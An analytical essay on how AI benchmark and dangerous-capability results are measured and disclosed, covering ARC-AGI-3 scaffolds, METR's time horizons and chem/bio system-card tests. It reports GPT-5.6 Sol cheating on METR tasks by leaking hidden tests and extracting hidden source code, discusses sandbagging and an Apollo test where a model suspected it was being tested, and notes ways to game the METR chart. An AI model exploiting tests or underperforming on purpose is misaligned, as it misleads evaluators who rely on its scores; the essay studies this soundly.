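ARC Prize at first planned to give official scores without a scaffold, using only a short prompt and a loop that passed moves to the game, because it thought a scaffold can contain much of its designer's intelligence. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% both times. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on an earlier benchmark,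 ARC-AGI-2, where a scaffold from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

ARC Prize now calls its minimal setup the Standard scaffold. It works in four steps.

1. The scaffold sends the model the current picture of the game as text, together with the record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with a move and any notes it wants to keep.
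3. The scaffold makes the move and adds the reply to the record, but does not keep the private reasoning.
4. The next turn begins, and the model has to work from the pictures, the moves and its own notes.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold in July 2026 also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture with 4,096 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 of them. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game. A model could therefore lose the start of that level before reaching the end, unless it kept copying its notes into new replies.

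The Provider Adapter scaffold uses features the model's provider designed for managing long conversations. The model still receives a picture and returns a move, but its private reasoning carries over to the next turn. In OpenAI's implementation, each request includes the ID of the previous response, which OpenAI's system uses to restore the reasoning behind that response. When the conversation grows too long, the system condenses it into a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

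ARC Prize can see the pictures, the moves and any notes in the model's replies, but only OpenAI can read the preserved reasoning. Outsiders therefore have less evidence of how Astra worked out a game under the adapter than under the Standard scaffold, even though both scaffolds are documented.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. With the official scaffold the model scored 13.3%. With retained reasoning and compaction it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI turned on both features together for the headline result, so that result does not show how much each contributed.

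OpenAI had an interest in showing that a low score was unfair, but its explanation is convincing. The model, the games and the scoring rule stayed the same, and both features are available to OpenAI's ordinary customers. Other researchers can repeat the experiment because the games are public.

It also changes how one should read earlier results. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the models' scores of 0.43% and 0.18% to failings in their reasoning. One failing was that a model identified the effect of a move but could not infer a general rule from it. A model that loses its earlier reasoning after every move might well fail this way. The analysis may still be partly right, since Sol made many mistakes even with its memory intact.

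According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that he rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer, if testers report them along with the cost. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal. By September ARC Prize had adopted the second scaffold and promised to report results from both. This meets the condition of criticism, since an outside critic found a fault in a published method and the tester changed its practice.

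### Astra's scores on the semi-private games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results only for the 55 semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
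| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter raised the score at every level and lowered the cost. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

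Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. Retained reasoning alone does not easily explain this result. If "none" switches private reasoning off, the adapter has no private reasoning to preserve, so the gain must come from compaction or some other difference between the scaffolds. The model may instead still reason a little, in which case the setting's name is misleading. ARC Prize cannot determine which is true by reading the preserved state.

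ARC Prize ran each setting once, so the small differences in the table mean little. The highest of the six adapter scores is 99.9%, and the other five range from 96.7% to 98.6%. Taking the highest of several scores, as with Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena, can add a point or two by luck, but luck can't account for the gap between the scaffolds. In the Standard column, "none" scored twice as much as "low", and a single run of each can't show whether that was chance.

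Every Astra run cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's own policy allows. An outsider with limited funds could not afford to repeat the test, even with permission to see the games.

### A comparison between different tests

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are for the semi-private games, but Astra used the adapter and Sol used the Standard scaffold. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison without mentioning the scaffolds. Buntz (2026) included both of Astra's results in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

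On the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of 54.9 points. Changing Astra's scaffold added another 37.2 points, which the news reports credited to the new model. Comparing the models on the adapter would require Sol's adapter score on the semi-private games. Its 38.3% comes from the public games, so it cannot be used for this comparison.

The Decoder had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores came from different games and different scaffolds. Sol's came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's was an official score, for which ARC Prize does not use public games.

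OpenAI's own figure for Astra also changed, from 98.6% in a draft of the launch announcement to 99.99% in the published version, according to TNW. The first number matches the run at maximum effort and the second is close to the run at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best result. TNW adds that ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn whatever a person can, although OpenAI had cited the score as evidence that it was.

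### Strong elicitation and controlled comparison

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators offers a good way to distinguish such scores. To find out whether a system can do a task, OpenAI recommends using the strongest scaffold and budget that a capable user could reasonably put together. For comparing two systems, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one scaffold or a small set chosen in advance. METR, for instance, keeps its scaffolds fixed within each batch of results it reports together.

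Astra's 99.9% is evidence of what the model can do under strong elicitation, and its 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% is a controlled comparison. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% does not control for the setup, and it does not show what either model can do under strong elicitation. OpenAI would allow a report to compare systems that each use their own best setup if it labels the comparison that way, but Sol did not have its best setup.

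Testing models on a shared scaffold can still be unfair if the scaffold discards something that one company's models rely on and another's do not. The Decoder reports a dispute over this problem, since ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. Reporting scores from both scaffolds is a sensible answer, because readers can see whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

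OpenAI's July advice goes further than its playbook by recommending that people who compare models rely on tests with retained reasoning and compaction, because these match real use. That is reasonable for a customer choosing a product. But when each provider supplies its own way of managing memory, the test compares whole systems, and a better score may come from better memory software.

### Why "it cannot" needs more disclosure than "it can"

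The difference between Astra's two scores also bears on what a tester may keep secret. Let p(M, s) be the share of tasks that model M completes with scaffold s. What the model can do under strong elicitation is the highest value over all the scaffolds that a capable user could build within a given budget:

C(M) = max p(M, s)

A single test measures p for one scaffold. Apart from chance and error, C is at least as high as the result and may be much higher. One real success therefore shows that a system can do a task, even if outsiders don't know how the tester set it up. But a claim that the model cannot do the task covers every scaffold in the set, including those nobody tried.

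Repeating a failed test does not remove this problem. If a model fails 30 independent attempts, its true success rate with that scaffold is probably below 10%, since a model with a 10% rate would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time. This does not show how the model would perform with a different scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 could have failed the Duke experiment's game any number of times without a harness and still scored 97.1% with one.

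A tester who reports that a model cannot do something should therefore disclose the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts, how the budget affected the score and how often the model refused. If results were still rising when the budget ran out, as on one of the British government's cyber ranges, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. The tester should also say whether the model might have failed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that a high score could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

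Disclosure turns a vague denial of a model's ability into a claim that others can refute by building a better scaffold, but it does not prove that the model is incapable. OpenAI could build a better scaffold for Sol because ARC Prize had published its own scaffold and some of the games. If both had been secret, outsiders could not have found out that missing memory explained much of the low score.

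Developers often use a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation to justify releasing a model. Readers most need to know in these cases how hard the tester tried to draw out the capability. If the scaffold is too hazardous to publish, a vetted outsider should at least see it.

### Faked, leaked and selected successes

The argument that one success is enough holds only if the success is genuine. A company that keeps both its tasks and its scaffold secret could invent a result or have a person supply the answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that the foundation cannot verify the authenticity of the self-reported scores it lists. For its official scores, ARC Prize runs the model itself, which makes this kind of fraud much harder. A company can therefore keep its scaffold private as long as someone independent observes the run.

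A success may also be due to the scaffold. ARC Prize's replay program wins every public game, and would do so with a weak model or no model at all. A success shows what the model and scaffold can do together. That may be enough to assess a danger, because a criminal can use the combination too. But to attribute the success to the model, a reader needs to know what the scaffold contributed. In a third setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solver, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

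If a game leaks, a model may win it from memory, and the win is then no evidence that the model can learn a new game, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. Leaks matter less when testing for some dangers, because a model that has memorised working instructions for a weapon can give them to a user whether or not it could have worked them out. ARC Prize relies on providers not to retain its games, but the adapter complicates that promise by keeping reasoning about a game from one request to the next. A provider could perhaps avoid storing that reasoning by returning it to the tester in encrypted form, but the testing policy does not explain how keeping the reasoning is compatible with not retaining the games.

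Selecting successes does no harm to a claim that a system can do something, provided that luck could not have produced them. A correct proof remains correct if the model needed a thousand attempts. Easy tasks are another matter. A player who moves at random wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 attempts, so the chance of at least one win in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (354/355)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

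A tester who published only that win would have shown nothing. ARC Prize aims to keep the chance of a random win below 1 in 10,000 per level, but allows a higher chance on the easy first levels. Publishing only selected runs also invalidates any claim about how often a system succeeds, so a tester who reports a success rate has to disclose every run.

### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can check some outputs without trusting the tester. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. A mathematician can check a published proof without knowing the scaffold, the budget or the number of failed attempts. If the proof is in Lean, like those in Epoch's benchmark of conjectures, a computer can check it. This works even if nobody outside the company can run the model.

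Such a proof is public evidence only that someone or something has produced a correct argument for the statement in the file. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what the announcement claims. The proof also doesn't show that the model found the argument without human help, so a company that wants credit for its model has to supply the transcripts or let an outsider watch a new attempt.

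A winning list of moves in a public ARC-AGI-3 game is similar. The games are deterministic, so anyone can enter the moves and see that they win, but a person rather than the model may have found them. Outsiders cannot check the moves for a semi-private game. Dangerous capabilities are harder to demonstrate publicly, because anyone who can easily check a working cyberattack or weapon design then possesses it. A vetted expert can check it and publish the verdict, but the public must then rely on the expert rather than on the output. Published outputs also cannot establish what a model is unable to do, however many a developer releases.

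## METR's time horizons, a published method with withheld tasks

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled human needs for each task. Newspapers and researchers often cite METR's chart of these "time horizons" as evidence that AI is improving exponentially. METR withholds about 85% of the tasks but publishes the results of the models' attempts at them, along with its analysis code, so outsiders can redo the statistics without reading most of the tasks.

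### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR explains how a test works on the page that carries its time-horizon chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

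1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt a task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. If it has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
2. METR chooses a scaffold for the model and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks.
3. The model attempts each test task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
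4. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag attempts that may have exploited a shortcut. Several human reviewers then decide whether to change the mark.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, and it simplifies to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

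Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The curve through both points has h = 120 minutes and β = 1, because 1/(1 + 30/120) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 480/120) = 0.2. The model's 50% horizon is two hours, although none of the tasks takes a human two hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which here is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model with that horizon can also have a success rate far from 50% on an individual two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

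The estimates are imprecise, especially for the strongest models. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because few tasks were too hard for the model. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. In a post for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers complained that many people overstate its precision.

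### What METR publishes

| Material | What METR publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 | Look for errors in those 34 |
| Human times | One figure for each task, measured or estimated | Test how much errors in the times would matter |
| Results | Success or failure of each attempt | Recalculate the horizons, but not see how a model succeeded |
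| Analysis code | The code that fits the curves | Find mistakes and try other curves |
| Scaffolds | The names of its reusable scaffolds, such as ReAct and Triframe | Run a similar setup on other tasks |

The 34 public tasks include all five in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, but only one of the 66 very short tasks. The remaining 28 come from HCAST, a larger collection of 157 software tasks. METR asks developers not to train on any of them.

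In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) reported that removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but cut that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of problem, and that a handful of tasks can change the result substantially.

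This comparison can reveal training on the public tasks, but not practice on problems like the private ones. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of all the tasks are public, and that in 2025 only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, where the best models' time horizons then were. A developer who trained a model on those topics could raise the model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally.

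### What outsiders did with the results

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's curves for 26 models from the public data. They confirmed METR's finding that the curves predict unseen results better if all models share one value of β. They then replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. This curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to o1, at about 40, fell within the flat range.

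In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praised the quality of the sample tasks but rejected human time as a measure of their difficulty for AI. Outsiders can test this objection with the published results. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well across the whole set. Marcus's objection is strongest for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time predicts little.

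The human times are themselves uncertain. METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, and the share is much higher among the long ones. When METR (2026) introduced the current set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* doubts the estimates for one of the contributor's own tasks, because METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one. Only someone who knew the task could tell that these public figures were the wrong way round.

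ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to test how much such errors matter. Accounting for humans who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

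The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the rate of growth stays the same. But an error that grows with task length changes it. Suppose METR's one-minute tasks are timed accurately, but it gave its longest tasks to its best people, so a task listed at eight hours would take a typical professional 16. Growth from one minute to that task's length would then be 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the published data and asked METR for more data.

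Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the human sample as very small and drawn from METR's peers. He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, since a program can score them all and few involve scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. METR had listed these limits itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI, and concludes that extrapolating the chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks a model can finish. Witkin's objection about realism and Naam's conclusion both question whether success on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work. Settling that requires evidence from ordinary work, which publishing the remaining 194 tasks would not provide.

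### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not choose the values of h and β that best fitted the results. It chose those that maximised

C · L(h, β) − β²

where L measures how well the curve fits and C was 10. The second term penalises steep curves, so all the curves came out a little too flat. A strong model succeeds on nearly all the short tasks, and a flat curve can match this only if it crosses 50% further out. The penalty therefore made strong models look stronger. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

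Anyone with the published results and code can change C and see how the horizons change, without access to any tasks or transcripts. METR logged the correction on the chart's page and explained it in its note two and a half weeks later. METR met the condition of criticism in this case because the published results changed, although it has not said whether an outsider or its own staff found the mistake.

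The note also includes other defensible ways to analyse the results. The table gives the effect of some of them on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjust for random errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Drop the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Drop the public tasks and adjust for random errors | 5 h 20 min |

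Giving the model extra successes on tasks under 15 minutes shortens its horizon, because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and removing them makes it fall more steeply. The adjustment for random errors also lowers the horizon, because the longest listed task times are likely to be overestimates. ErnestScribbler's allowance for failed human attempts raises it by a similar amount, so nobody can say with confidence whether the published figure is too high or too low. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours includes every figure in the table.

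Outsiders find it much harder to check the tasks for mistakes. When METR moved to the current version in January, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was faulty. It also added 73 tasks. In the new version, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR reran several models on both its old and new testing software and found that the software explained little of the change. Readers can confirm the new horizons from the published results, but they have to trust METR's judgment that the rewritten private tasks are better than the old ones.

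### Three ways to count cheating

A model can pass a task by exploiting a fault in the test instead of solving the problem. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about six hours. The decision not to count those successes changed the result more than the March correction did.

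METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

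| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The invented model from earlier shows how the rule can matter so much. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 20, cheats in 30 and fails in 50. Counting the cheating as failure gives a 20% success rate and the same two-hour horizon. Leaving it out raises the rate to about 29% and the horizon to about two hours and 40 minutes. Counting it as success raises the rate to 50% and the horizon to eight hours. Sol's figures differ even more because the set has so few long tasks. With the cheating attempts left out, METR had no results for several of those tasks, which left almost no data to hold down the upper end of the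 curve.

METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the most sensible of the three for measuring whether a model can do the work. It may still give too low a figure, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating could give too high a figure, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Counting cheating as success combines skill at software with skill at cheating. Readers worried about AI agents that break rules might want to know about the second skill, but they would learn more from a separate figure.

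Readers can weigh these arguments without any records. They could also recalculate all three horizons from a list that marked each attempt as an honest success, a cheating attempt or a failure. To check whether METR marked a particular attempt correctly, they would need the transcript and usually the task's instructions, because a trick allowed in one task may be forbidden in another. To find cheating that METR missed, they would have to read the unflagged transcripts. Readers therefore have to trust the judgements behind GPT-5.4's drop from 13 hours to six.

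METR could make these judgements easier to trust without publishing the transcripts. It could report how often its reviewers disagreed, the kind of information Piccinini found missing from the experiment by Lutz and colleagues. It could also let an outside expert mark a random sample of flagged and unflagged attempts, much as auditors checked a sample of the Six Cities records. The prompts are worth disclosing too, since METR believes that the wording of the scaffold and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

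METR considered none of Sol's three figures robust and did not add the model to the chart. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it, so the conclusion that mattered most for safety depended partly on information from the company being tested.

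OpenAI also had the right to review the report and could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this, adding that it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI could not block parts of the evaluation that used only public information, so the time horizon was less vulnerable to interference than the conclusions about risk.

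### Open-ended tasks in the November update

METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that by February 2026 the strongest models were already close to exhausting its current set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

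These tasks partly address Witkin's complaint that a program scores everything, but their results are harder for outsiders to check because nobody can rerun a staff member's opinion that a design is useless. But a task that asks for a new evaluation has no stored answer to leak, so METR would risk less by publishing some of the rejected designs with its reasons. Other researchers could then say whether they agreed.

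## Biological and chemical weapons tests in developers' system cards

METR withholds most of its tasks to keep them out of models' training data. Testers who assess whether a model can help make a biological or chemical weapon also have to guard against misuse of their questions. Developers run many of these tests themselves and report the results in system cards, which they publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. For most readers, a system card is the main evidence that a model falls short of a danger threshold.

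### From test results to a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, defines both. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

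Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5.1.

These two findings need different evidence. A developer can treat a model as having reached CB-1 on suspicion, and a mistake would mainly lead to unnecessary safeguards. To deny that a model has reached CB-2, the developer has to argue that the model lacks a capability, and such a claim depends heavily on elicitation, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model showed.

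An easy test can sometimes settle the matter. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks an expert's skill at troubleshooting, but a model that scores higher may still lack it. Suppose that a dangerous model would pass such a test 95% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time, and that the tester initially sees a 30% chance of danger. If the model fails, the chance falls to

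(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 4%

A pass raises it only to about 45%.

Once models pass the easy tests, developers can no longer use those tests to rule out danger. According to a summary of Claude Opus 4's *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out in 2025 that the model had reached the first of the company's danger thresholds at the time, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on scores that rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can use more evidence, but outsiders find it harder to tell which result would have changed the conclusion.

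For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It found that the two models differed only modestly, and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes similar reasoning about an earlier model and thinks it makes sense. The reasoning is sound for two models of similar ability, but any uncertainty about the older model carries over to the newer one. Anthropic held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for previous models. Modest gains also add up, so the fifth model in a series may be far ahead of the first even if each looks much like the one before.

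The definition of CB-2 has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet it now, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it also said in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds closer to the old threshold. Readers comparing findings from different months need to know which definition applied.

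### What Anthropic told readers about its tests

The finding on Opus 5.5 depends on Mythos 5.1, so the tests of Mythos 5.1 matter for both models. Anthropic ran most of them in-house. In some, people worked with the model and judged its help. The two automated tests for CB-2 used biology with peaceful applications. One required the model to analyse and design RNA sequences, and the other concerned the protein shell of AAV, a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

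*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the LessWrong forum, examines what Anthropic published about these tests. The table combines its findings with those of *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which looked at the system card for Claude Opus 4.

| Item | What Anthropic told readers | What readers still lacked |
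| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions (Opus 4) | One private test had 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps in making them | A sample question |
| Human baseline (Opus 4) | How experts scored on a virology test | A labelled margin of error for the model's score |
| Expert judges (Mythos 5.1) | Three experts gave feedback on its help with chemical weapons | A clear total for all the expert tests, which may be under ten |
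| Elicitation (Mythos 5.1) | On the RNA task, people had two to three hours; the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens | Scores with a larger budget |
| Outside testers (Mythos 5.1) | METR assessed its effect on AI research | Any independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks |

The small number of experts is a serious weakness, since the CB-2 finding depends mainly on their judgement. If 30% of qualified experts would say that the model could replace a specialist, the chance that none of three experts picked at random would say so is 0.7³, or about 34%. With ten experts it would be about 3%. Anthropic could publish the exact number of experts without helping anyone make a weapon.

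According to the review, the model may also have had too little computing power on the RNA task, and the people had an estimated 2 to 10 times as many resources. The review uses prices of $50 for a million tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a researcher's time. At those prices, two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, not counting the graphics processor. Cost is a crude measure of effort, however. Anthropic could address the concern by repeating the task with ten million tokens and publishing both scores.

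Despite these objections, the reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Anthropic had published enough for outsiders to form their own view and find weaknesses in the tests. But the reviewers relied on evidence that Anthropic had produced and selected, so their agreement does not confirm that evidence. They want a third party to see all the private data behind such a finding, ask questions about it and publish a conclusion.

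Readers can easily mistake outside testing of one danger for outside testing of all of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) explains that it looked only at AI research and development, over ten business days, and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Its work is therefore not evidence for the finding on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

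### The Virology Capabilities Test

A tester can withhold dangerous questions and still explain a test thoroughly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological security, keeps the questions of its Virology Capabilities Test private, but Götting and colleagues described the test in a public paper in 2025. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to its 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Many include images, and many require tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out.

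Human experts also answered questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet, and scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts in those specialities.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes tests of its own model, says the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The questions can still be useful to an attacker, because many of the techniques for studying a virus are also used to produce one. The test therefore measures knowledge that bears on the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

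Although the public cannot see the questions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on versions of the test in 2025. Reed and colleagues show how much the version can affect scores. In OpenAI's report on o3, the model had to pick the single correct answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. With five options, a random guess has a one in five chance of being right in the first format and a one in 31 chance in the second. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

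OpenAI published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder format, so it did not ignore the advice. But its results did not show a probable improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. Readers learned of the improvement because someone other than the developer had the questions and could rerun the test. The gap was 9 points on 322 questions, and the usual margin of error is about 7.5 points if the two results are treated as independent samples, so the evidence for an improvement is good but not overwhelming.

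Newer results are also hard to compare. The Beam report lists 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that don't require images. Experts scored 21.1% on this subset. A score of about 50% on 107 questions would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The number of questions has also changed since the 2025 paper, so readers need to know which version of the test a score comes from.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the virology test as evidence about CB-1. Mowshowitz judged Opus 5's virology results marginally better than Mythos 5's. Since o3 had already outperformed most experts in 2025, small gains since then are weak evidence about danger. They are even weaker evidence about CB-2, which concerns novel weapons rather than known laboratory procedures.

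### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can answer questions about laboratory work better than an expert without making a beginner competent at it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material.

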